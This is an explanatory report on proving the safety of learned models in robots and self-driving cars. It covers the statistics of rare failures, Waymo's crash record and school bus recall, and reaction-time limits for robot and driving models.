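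| Safe state | Standstill in a suitable place | Standstill, usually without power | Stable posture, reached under power | Controlled landing, or ending the flight over clear ground |
| Rules specific to learned models | ISO/PAS 8800 | Third-party assessment of "self-evolving" safety functions from January 2027 | Same as for industrial robots | EASA guidance and proposed specifications |

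## How much can tests and road records prove about rare accidents?

The standards in the previous sections require failure rates far too low to observe in an ordinary test programme. Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware, but the maker of a learned model has to run it and count the failures, which takes an enormous number of runs for rare accidents.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot arm completes n runs without a dangerous failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, and statisticians by convention reject any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject satisfies

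(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/300, or 1%, after 300 clean runs. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs can't show that. A robot arm that fails once in every 150 runs on average would still complete 300 runs without a failure about 13% of the time. If the arm does one run a minute, a 1% failure rate means a failure about every 100 minutes, which may be tolerable if the arm drops a cup but not if it crushes someone's finger.

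| Claim to support with 95% confidence | Record needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The robot fails in fewer than 1% of runs | 300 runs |
| The machine fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours | 30 million hours |
| The car's death rate is below the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |

Performance level d, the default for a robot's protective stop, means ten million hours between dangerous failures at its strict end. To support that figure by testing alone, one robot would have to run non-stop for about 3,400 years, or a thousand robots for almost three and a half years.

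The 275-million-mile figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance depends on the death rate from human driving, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, it is between 214 and 272 million miles.

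If one failure occurs instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so a car involved in one death would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is modestly better takes billions of miles, according to Kalra and Paddock.

### When 300 runs count as 103

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but robots are usually tested in sessions. A team might set up the table, calibrate the camera and do 20 runs in one morning with the same objects under the same lights. If the calibration is good, all 20 runs benefit from it, so the twentieth success adds less information than the first.

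Statisticians measure this similarity with an intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs in the same session are no more alike than runs in different sessions, and 1 if every run in a session has the same outcome. For sessions of m runs, the effective number of independent runs is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 300 runs in 15 sessions of 20 with a correlation of 0.1, this gives 300 / 2.9, or about 103 independent trials, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 2.9%. The formula was designed for estimating averages, so it gives only a rough correction for a record with no failures. If the correlation were 1, the team would have only 15 independent trials and an upper bound near 20%.

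Shorter sessions would make the same 300 runs count for more. Split into 60 sessions of five, they would count as about 214. This takes more work because the team has to rearrange the table, lights and objects 60 times, but those changes provide much of the useful evidence.

A team also can't estimate ρ, the correlation between runs in the same session, from a record with no failures, because the success rate is the same in every session. It has to use earlier tests that included failures. Cars have the same problem on a larger scale. A thousand taxis in one city run the same software and drive through the same fog on the same morning, so their miles are not a thousand independent samples.

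### What simulation adds

Most road miles contain nothing dangerous, so most test driving reveals little about accidents. Simulation lets developers skip those miles. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 100,000 miles, and a simulated car completes 3,000 varied versions of the event without hitting the child. By the rule of three, the car fails in at most 0.1% of such encounters, or at most one collision per 100 million miles. On real roads, 3,000 encounters would take 300 million miles.

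This calculation depends on a reliable estimate of how often children run into the road, and it covers only that danger. The simulated incidents also have to resemble what real children do. Most importantly, the simulated car must fail in the same situations as the real one.

Developers can check this with paired trials, running the same scenario in the simulator and on a test track (with a dummy instead of a child). Suppose they repeat 200 of the 3,000 scenarios on the track and the outcomes always agree. By the rule of three, the real car could still fail in up to 1.5% of scenarios in which the simulated car succeeds. Adding this to the 0.1% from the simulator gives 1.6%, so the bound on collisions rises from one to 16 per 100 million miles. To lower the bound on disagreement to 0.1%, developers would need 3,000 track tests that all agree with the simulator, which is the track testing that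 simulation was meant to avoid.

Testers can learn more from each test by comparing simulated and real measurements instead of outcomes. Suppose the simulated stopping distance has always been within 20 cm of the real one, and the simulated car stops three metres short of the dummy. The error would have to be 15 times that 20 cm limit for the real car to hit the dummy. This is good evidence that the real car would stop in time, as long as large errors have the same causes as small ones. Testers can't infer much from it about a wet leaf on the lens if the simulator doesn't model wet leaves.

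Developers can also test parts of the simulator separately, for example by checking whether a pedestrian detector makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on photographs of the same scenes. For robot arms, they can run several controllers in simulation and on a real arm. If the controllers rank in the same order in both, the simulator is good enough to choose the best one, though the failure rates it predicts may still be wrong.

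Waymo researchers used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results suggest that the software avoids many deadly human mistakes, such as speeding through a red light. But the sample includes only crashes that humans had, so it leaves out any that only a self-driving car would cause.

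### Old miles and new software

Strictly, test results apply only to the software version tested. An update starts a new record, and so does a repair after a failure, even though the repair probably improved the machine. The problem is worse for learned models because retraining can change behaviour that developers did not intend to change.

Waymo's total driverless mileage grew from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, or almost 17 million miles a month. If Waymo released new software every month, no version would accumulate more than about 17 million miles. Even if none of those miles involved a fatal crash, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 18 per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate in the cities where Waymo drives.

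Changes in more common outcomes show up sooner. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes in 17 million miles, roughly a month of driving for its fleet, while its own cars would have about 11. One month is therefore enough to notice if a new version loses most of its advantage in injury crashes, but much too short to detect a new cause of fatal crashes.

Waymo pools the miles from all its versions. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each version, and that researchers also pool manufacturers and versions when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. The pooled data show whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes so far. Whether next month's version will do the same depends on how similar it is to the earlier ones. Developers can check this by replaying recorded drives through the new software, rerunning old test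 scenarios, and releasing it to a few cars first. Those checks mostly cover situations the developers already know about.

### Waymo's crash record

Most comparisons with human drivers concern Waymo alone, because few of its competitors publish their mileage by city and year as it does. The newest comparison from insurers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin). The data cover 2021 to 2024 and exclude motorways. The paper is a preprint and had not yet passed peer review.

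Companies have had to report even scraped bumpers to the federal regulator, NHTSA, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. To make the two comparable, the three researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They counted doubtful cases as reportable. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

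| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
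| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction of 68% is well established in this data, because even the smallest reduction in the interval is 60%. The estimates in the last two rows are much less certain, because researchers divided a small number of crashes by type. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

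The newest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025), the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than the human benchmarks.

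Waymo has since updated these figures on its website, using similar methods. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 271.3 million miles. The 95% figure means that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, where average drivers would have had 58. Even with so few crashes, the confidence interval runs from an 85% to a 99% reduction if the 58 is treated as exact. The count of three could be slightly too low because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

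Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the general driving population. The paper also reports reductions of 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars, many of which have automatic braking. Claims don't depend on how researchers read crash descriptions, so the similar result makes it less likely that Waymo's advantage comes from how people classify crashes.

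### Which human drivers?

The choice of benchmark changes the results a lot. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. In Phoenix, this correction explains almost all of the difference between the IIHS benchmark of 1.33 and Waymo's 1.95. In San Francisco, it would only raise 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to location, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

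Waymo's local weighting is fairer in principle, because a taxi that operates downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But the 90% reduction Waymo claims for San Francisco depends heavily on this statistical adjustment. With the IIHS method, the reduction there is 76% for injury crashes and 35% for all reportable crashes.

Even in a deliberately unfavourable comparison, Waymo's injury crash rate is 55% lower than that of human drivers. The comparison uses Waymo's fullest count of its own injury crashes, 0.67 per million miles, and the lower IIHS figure for human drivers, 1.49. The two figures cover different periods and use different definitions, and these differences make Waymo look worse.

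Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so neither can show whether Waymo meets the UN rules' higher standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo's pre-release tests use a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but the company says it can't calculate a matching crash rate because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel. Teoh and colleagues point out that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

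Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. IIHS lacked the mileage data to correct for this difference, so part of the reduction in injuries may come from slower roads.

Empty cars also make Waymo look safer. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of crash types by an independent author, looked at more serious crashes across all operators. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The driverless share rose to 44% when only cars with passengers were counted, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars are in 82% fewer crashes with a deployed airbag.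 This is a good answer for the overall crash rate, but empty seats still lower the injury figures.

A less obvious weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify them and found that its classifications tended to follow the company's framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. The descriptions also left out facts recorded elsewhere in the same reports, such as a deployed airbag or the presence of police. The IIHS researchers read the descriptions themselves, which should help, but reading them couldn't reveal what a company had left out.

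In their own check, 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report had involved police. If police were also involved in 16% of Waymo's 308 driverless crashes in that group, and all of those crashes should have counted, the total would rise from 64 to about 113. Waymo's crash rate would then be 44% below the human rate instead of 68%. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore quite uncertain, but removing it would take several large errors in the same direction.

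### Deaths are still too rare to compare

IIHS found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. That rate is higher than the national death rate because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and covers only city streets. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have none about a third of the time. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes is therefore hardly any evidence that it is safer than human drivers.

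Over 271 million miles, average drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had been involved in no more than one, it could claim with 95% confidence to be below the human rate. Two would be slightly too many to support that claim. This is only a rough estimate, because Waymo has added a city and changed its mix of roads since 2024.

Waymo vehicles have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Human-driven cars also get hit while stopped, so a fair comparison has to include such crashes on both sides. But these crashes are weak evidence of how well the software drives, and there are so few deaths that each one noticeably changes the result.

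In its March 2026 figures, Waymo acknowledged that it had too few miles to compare deaths separately, so it counted them with serious injuries. The large reduction in that combined category makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it, because a rare defect could cause few injuries overall and still be deadly when it occurs. IIHS president David Harkey described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

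### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, it turned out that Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

Atlanta's school district reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin district counted 19 in the first months of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one in which a Waymo drove past the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Nobody was injured.

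Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and drive it on to clear the way. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes this explanation from the recall documents. Waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both sensible rules, but the software gave the wrong one priority. No sensor had failed, and in the terms of ISO 21448 this looks like an insufficiency of specification rather than a fault.

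According to the same documents, the problem came from software released from 20 August 2025 onwards. If that is right, an update made the car worse while its record from earlier miles still looked good. But Atlanta's count goes back to May, so either the earliest cases had another cause or the defect predates that software.

Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet by 17 November. In December, it filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (Wilkins, 2025). This kind of software recall formally records a defect and its repair without taking cars off the road. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). His statement gave no figures for Waymo's cars or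 for human drivers.

The Austin district reported a 20th violation by 1 December, after the update. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district counted at least five violations after Waymo first told it about a fix. The counts may differ because the new software took time to reach every car. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, and that Waymo refused.

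In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

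That reply is consistent with NHTSA's findings, since Waymo may have needed a second or third repair. But the eight months without a citation include the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera on the bus and an official who acts on the video. A count of encounters would be more convincing, and Waymo should be able to produce one from its cars' recordings. To show that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, on different roads and with buses approaching from both directions.

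### Construction zones and other companies

Waymo may have a second defect that persisted after a repair. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an article on an Albanian news site, reports that the company issued a recall in June 2026 because its cars could enter closed construction zones. In November, according to the article, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after cars drove into closed sections. Both claims need confirmation from the regulators, since an Albanian news site is a distant source for decisions by American authorities. If both are correct, the crash comparisons above would barely reflect this problem, because those comparisons cover only surface streets.

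Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had come out from behind a parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. The car had slowed considerably before the impact.

NHTSA is investigating Avride, which runs robotaxis with Uber, over 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas. Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, reports that the cars changed lanes improperly and hit stationary objects, including a dumpster. One person had a minor injury. Each car had a safety monitor on board who did not prevent the crash, and only one crash report mentions the monitor trying to intervene. Without Avride's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether its crash rate is high.

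The federal inquiry into Tesla that BGR mentions started from 58 incident reports about its self-driving technology. In most Teslas with this technology, a driver is still responsible for the car, so the reports reflect how software and driver perform together and can't be compared directly with Waymo's driverless record. None of these inquiries had by itself established that a company's cars crash more often than human drivers. Investigators look for defects, and one defect can justify a recall whatever the overall crash rate.

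### How a safe average can hide a defect

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticises the IIHS study for counting only collisions and leaving out incidents where cars pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. The study does leave these out, but including the school bus incidents would barely have changed its result.

In late 2025, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, or about 30 million between the start of the Austin school year and 1 December. At its usual crash rate, Waymo would have about 20 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 113 for average human drivers. The two school districts reported 26 violations in total, a few of them before this period. If one in ten of those violations had injured a child, Waymo would have had fewer than 23 injury crashes. Its reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen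 only from 82% to 80%, even though most people would consider three injured children an outrage.

The average crash rate barely reflects the defect because cars rarely meet stopped school buses and most violations end without a collision. A lower crash rate benefits everyone on the road a little, while the defect mainly endangers children getting on or off a bus. The parents in Austin can therefore believe Waymo's crash figures and still reasonably ask it to keep its cars away from the buses.

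Software defects also repeat across a fleet. If one human driver passes a stopped school bus, perhaps because they were looking at a phone, the next will probably stop. Every Waymo with the same software is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation until the company fixes the defect. A fix can reach thousands of cars within days, faster than any campaign could improve human driving, but if it doesn't work, the whole fleet keeps the defect.

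A safety case can address this by making separate claims about the crash rate and the response to school buses. The performance indicator for the second claim would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, with a threshold that triggers restrictions before a child gets hurt.

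## How fast must the system react, and can a learned model keep up?

In the school bus incidents, Waymo's software chose the wrong action. A learned model can also cause an accident when it chooses the right action, if the command reaches the brakes or motors too late. Developers therefore have to work out how much time the machine has in a dangerous situation and show that it responds within that time.

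### How much time a fault leaves

ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). The car has to detect the fault and reach a safe state before that time runs out. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains the requirement, which amounts to:

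detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Detection includes confirming that a signal is faulty. Suppose a steering fault would take a car out of its lane in 500 milliseconds (ms). A monitor checks the steering every 100 ms and waits for three bad readings in a row, so that one noisy reading doesn't cause a false alarm. If the fault occurs just after a check, the third bad reading comes 300 ms later. Switching to backup steering takes another 150 ms, so the car is safe after 450 ms. If the monitor checked every 200 ms, detection alone would take 600 ms, which is too long. The system could react to the first bad reading instead, but there would be more false alarms.

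*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that the standard requires engineers to identify this interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how. The 2024 paper on determining these intervals adds that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. For example, one team might choose the moment the car touches the lane marking, and another the moment it enters the path of oncoming traffic. The second team's monitor would have more time to react to the same fault.

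A driverless car may also have to keep driving after a fault, using a second set of driving functions. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires the logic that switches between the two sets to meet ASIL D and to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval.

If the model simply fails to recognise a pedestrian, there is no fault to measure the interval from. The car still has only a limited time to brake, so developers must calculate a deadline from speeds and distances. Robot standards already include this calculation for machines that work near people.

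### The distance a robot needs

In speed and separation monitoring, the necessary distance depends on how far both the person and the robot can move before the robot stops. For constant speeds towards each other, the formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* is equivalent to

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + v_r²/2a + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the reaction time, t_s is the braking time and a is the robot's deceleration. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor's detection boundary, and Z for errors in the measured positions.

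ISO/TS 15066 assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres a second if no sensor measures their speed. Suppose a robot moves at 1.0 metre a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and then brakes at 2.0 m/s², so it takes another 0.5 seconds to stop.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the system reacts | 1.6 × 0.2 | 0.32 m |
| Person walks while the robot brakes | 1.6 × 0.5 | 0.80 m |
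| Robot moves before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| Robot moves while it brakes | 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 m |
| Allowances C and Z | – | 0.33 m |
| **Total** | | **1.90 m** |

Each further 100 ms of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the required distance, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second. If the factory has no more space, the robot has to move more slowly. With the same 1.90 metres and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, its top speed falls to about 0.54 metres a second. If the reaction takes almost a second, the robot can't move at all, because the person would use up the whole distance before the robot reacted.

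The same principle applies to other machines. ISO 13855:2024 covers the distance between a protective device and the hazard. According to the trade magazine Motion and Mechatronics, its formula multiplies approach speed by time and adds allowances.

A slow vision-language-action model (VLA) increases this distance when the model itself has to detect the person, as it does in most driverless cars. If a laser scanner and a separate safety-rated stop protect people instead, t_r is the time the scanner and the stop take to respond, however long the VLA takes to plan.

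### Where the reaction time goes

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested such an arrangement on a robot arm. A neural network found people or individual body parts in images from a depth camera, and the arm slowed to a speed at which contact would be safe. In a screwing task, this cut the cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. This was a feasibility study, and the system had no safety certification.

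The researchers measured the delay by having the robot's controller switch on a light bulb in the camera's view and timing how long the arm took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken an image, because the system had to finish processing that image, which didn't show the light, before it could process the next one. A person who steps into view just after the camera takes an image causes the same extra delay.

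Reaction time generally consists of sensing, perception, inference (running the model that chooses a response), communication and actuation. In an end-to-end model, perception and inference are a single stage. The figures below are an invented but plausible breakdown of the example's 0.2 seconds.

| Stage | What it includes | Usual time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Waiting for the next image and transferring it | 25 ms | 45 ms |
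| Perception | Finding the person and calculating the distance | 30 ms | 45 ms |
| Inference | Choosing a response | 30 ms | 60 ms |
| Communication | Sending the command to the robot's controller | 5 ms | 20 ms |
| Actuation | Motors or brakes begin to slow the robot | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| **Total** | | **110 ms** | **200 ms** |

Using the usual total in the formula would make the protective distance 23 cm too short for the slowest cases. Adding up the longest times is cautious, because they will rarely all occur together. But one overloaded processor can delay several stages at once, so engineers can't assume the delays are independent.

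The whole machine can also respond too late even when each stage meets its own deadline, so the relevant limit is on the whole chain from sensor to actuator. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes this problem in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. In its example, one timer starts part of the perception work every 100 ms and another starts the control work every 30 ms. Data that just misses both timers waits for up to 130 ms, in addition to the computing time. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.8 metres in 130 ms.

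Splitting a function across several computers in the car adds communication delays. Moving it to one central computer can reduce these delays, but according to the 2024 paper on automotive architectures, that computer then becomes a single point of failure.

### Why average speed is not enough

Suppose a pedestrian detector receives ten images a second and must process each within 100 ms. A detector that usually takes 40 ms, but takes 300 ms on one image in every 1,000, will miss the deadline 36 times an hour. One that always takes 90 ms will never miss it, even though its average time is more than twice as long.

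Safety engineers want a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. For a small program on a simple processor, they can analyse the longest path through the code. This is harder for driving software, which shares fast memory, several processor cores and a graphics processor (GPU) with other programs. Yano and Azumi find that a fixed bound on such hardware is too pessimistic, while the longest measured time plus a safety margin may be too short.

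Bricher and Müller tested each of their algorithms for 300 seconds, which would give only 3,000 results even at ten measurements a second. By the rule of three from the previous section, up to one run in 1,000 could take longer than the slowest one measured, even if the runs were independent. Bricher and Müller call for extra margins to cover hardware faults and communication delays.

Engineers can instead estimate the probability that a computation exceeds a given time, and match it to the failure rate they can accept. This is hard at the highest integrity levels, where the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. A system that runs ten times a second completes 36,000 runs an hour, so if every late result were dangerous, fewer than about three runs in ten trillion could be late. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take around 34,000 years of continuous operation. The comparison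 is only illustrative, because ISO 26262 applies this target to hardware failures, but it explains why Yano and Azumi assume that some deadlines will be missed and require a fail-safe response when they are.

### Why inference time is hard to predict

A neural network of fixed size performs much the same calculations on every image, so most of the variation in its inference time comes from the work before and after those calculations and from other programs using the same hardware. This variation makes inference time harder to bound.

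**Shared accelerators and memory.** A GPU may run an object detector, a planner and a display at the same time. If their requests queue in order of arrival, an urgent one can wait behind several unimportant ones. Programs also compete for memory, so a calculation can slow down even when it has a processor to itself.

Crowded scenes take more computation because more pedestrians and more lidar points mean more objects to track and more paths to predict. Yano and Azumi argue that engineers should model this scene-dependent work separately rather than treat it as random variation. This matters because crowded scenes also tend to be the dangerous ones. Suppose a car spends 1% of its time at crowded crossings and misses deadlines only there. If it misses 0.1% of its deadlines overall, it misses 10% of them at those crossings.

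A language model that explains its plan before acting also takes longer when it writes more, because it generates text piece by piece. If each piece takes 20 ms, a plan of 20 pieces takes 0.4 seconds and a plan of 200 takes 4 seconds. Developers can cap the length, but then they need a safe way to handle an unfinished plan.

A robot can send its camera images to a model on a more powerful computer elsewhere, but each decision then depends on a network. A wireless link may usually add only a few milliseconds of delay, but it can still fail without warning when the robot drives behind a metal shelf.

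### How fast are robot and driving models?

Developers have published inference times for several well-known models. Google DeepMind's RT-2, Physical Intelligence's π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1 are VLAs. UniAD and VAD are research models for end-to-end driving, and the times for both come from the 2023 VAD paper.

| Model | Year | Hardware | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, largest version | 2023 | Several Google TPUs, over a network | About 330–1,000 ms |
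| π0 | 2024 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 73 ms, or 86 ms over a network |
| GR00T N1 | 2025 | Nvidia L40 | 64 ms for 16 actions |
| UniAD | 2023 | Nvidia A100 | 556 ms |
| VAD-Base | 2023 | Nvidia RTX 3090 | 224 ms |

These models are one to three years old, and newer ones may be faster. The differences between rows also reflect different hardware and tasks. None of the figures is a worst-case bound, and all exclude at least some sensing and actuation time. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.1 metres during one run of VAD-Base and 7.7 metres during one run of UniAD. Both ran on desktop or data-centre GPUs, which use more power than many vehicle computers.

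*Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) gives an example specification for a robot controlled by a VLA. It requires inference to run 100 times a second and take at most 8 ms each time. The fastest VLA in the table takes eight times as long. A model can still supply 100 actions a second by producing many in each run, but most of those actions then rely on an old image.

Executing a batch of actions before running the model again can add more delay than inference does. On robots that carry out 50 actions a second, π0's developers ran the model every half second and executed 25 actions between runs. If someone reaches towards the arm just after the camera takes an image, at least 0.57 seconds can pass before the model's actions reflect it. A person can walk about 0.9 metres in that time. Making the network twice as fast would shorten the delay by less than 40 ms unless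 the robot also ran the model more often.

### Jitter, old images and expired checks

Delays are easier to correct for when they are constant. If the warehouse truck is moving at 1.5 metres a second and always reacts 80 ms after taking an image, its controller can correct for the 12 cm the truck has moved in that time. If the delay varies between 20 and 200 ms, the truck may have moved anywhere from 3 to 30 cm. This variation, called jitter, makes the correction unreliable even if the average delay stays the same.

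A truck that receives speed commands may continue at its last speed if the next command is unexpectedly delayed. Engineers can prevent this by giving each command an expiry time, after which the truck brakes.

Sensor data can also be out of date by the time a model uses it. Driving software combines camera images and lidar scans that may come from slightly different moments. A cyclist crossing the road at 5 metres a second moves 30 cm in 60 ms, so accurate measurements taken 60 ms apart can differ by that much. The model may merge the measurements into a wrong position or treat them as two cyclists. Developers therefore need to limit the age of the data and the time difference between sensors, as well as the total delay.

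Safety checks also become outdated. Lee and colleagues describe a filter that approves a steering command because the resulting path is safe. But the model took too long to produce the command, so it reaches the motors late, when the path may no longer be safe. The filter has recorded that the path is safe, and the scheduler has recorded that the task is late, but no part of the system combines the two facts and triggers a fallback.

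For example, a filter might detect nobody within 2 metres of the warehouse truck, but if the truck acts on that result 300 ms later, a person could be half a metre closer. Engineers can repeat the check immediately before the truck acts, reject approvals that are too old, or add the distance a person could cover during the longest possible delay. The extra distance protects people even when the system is slow, but it also makes the truck stop more often for people who were never in danger.

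### What tests on ROS 2 show

Autoware and many robots run on ROS 2, middleware that passes data between programs and determines when they run. ROS 2 programs consist of callbacks, functions that start when a timer fires or a message arrives. Several callbacks can form a chain, such as one that turns a lidar scan into a collision estimate.

By default, ROS 2 doesn't account for which chains matter most for safety. Once a callback starts, it must finish before its thread can run another. Developers can declare a deadline for messages, but Lee and colleagues explain that the middleware only detects missed deadlines. Declaring a deadline doesn't reserve the processor or network time needed to meet it.

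GPUs make the problem worse because programs normally send requests straight to the device driver, which ignores the chains' priorities. *PAAM* (Enright, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a separate program that receives all requests for an accelerator and sorts them into groups by priority. If the GPU supports it, a request from a higher-priority group can interrupt one from a lower-priority group. Within a group, requests run one at a time in order of priority.

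This limits how long an urgent request can wait. Suppose eight chains each send one request that takes 10 ms. If the most urgent request arrives last and the GPU handles requests in order of arrival, the urgent one finishes after 80 ms. With PAAM, it waits for at most one less urgent request in its own group and finishes within 20 ms, plus a small overhead. A less urgent chain also has to wait for every more urgent request that arrives in the meantime.

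Enright and colleagues tested PAAM on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, with a benchmark modelled on Autoware's lidar processing. They added GPU work to most of its callbacks and measured the critical chain from lidar to collision estimate. For comparison, they also tested PiCAS, an earlier method that prioritises important chains on the main processor but not on the GPU.

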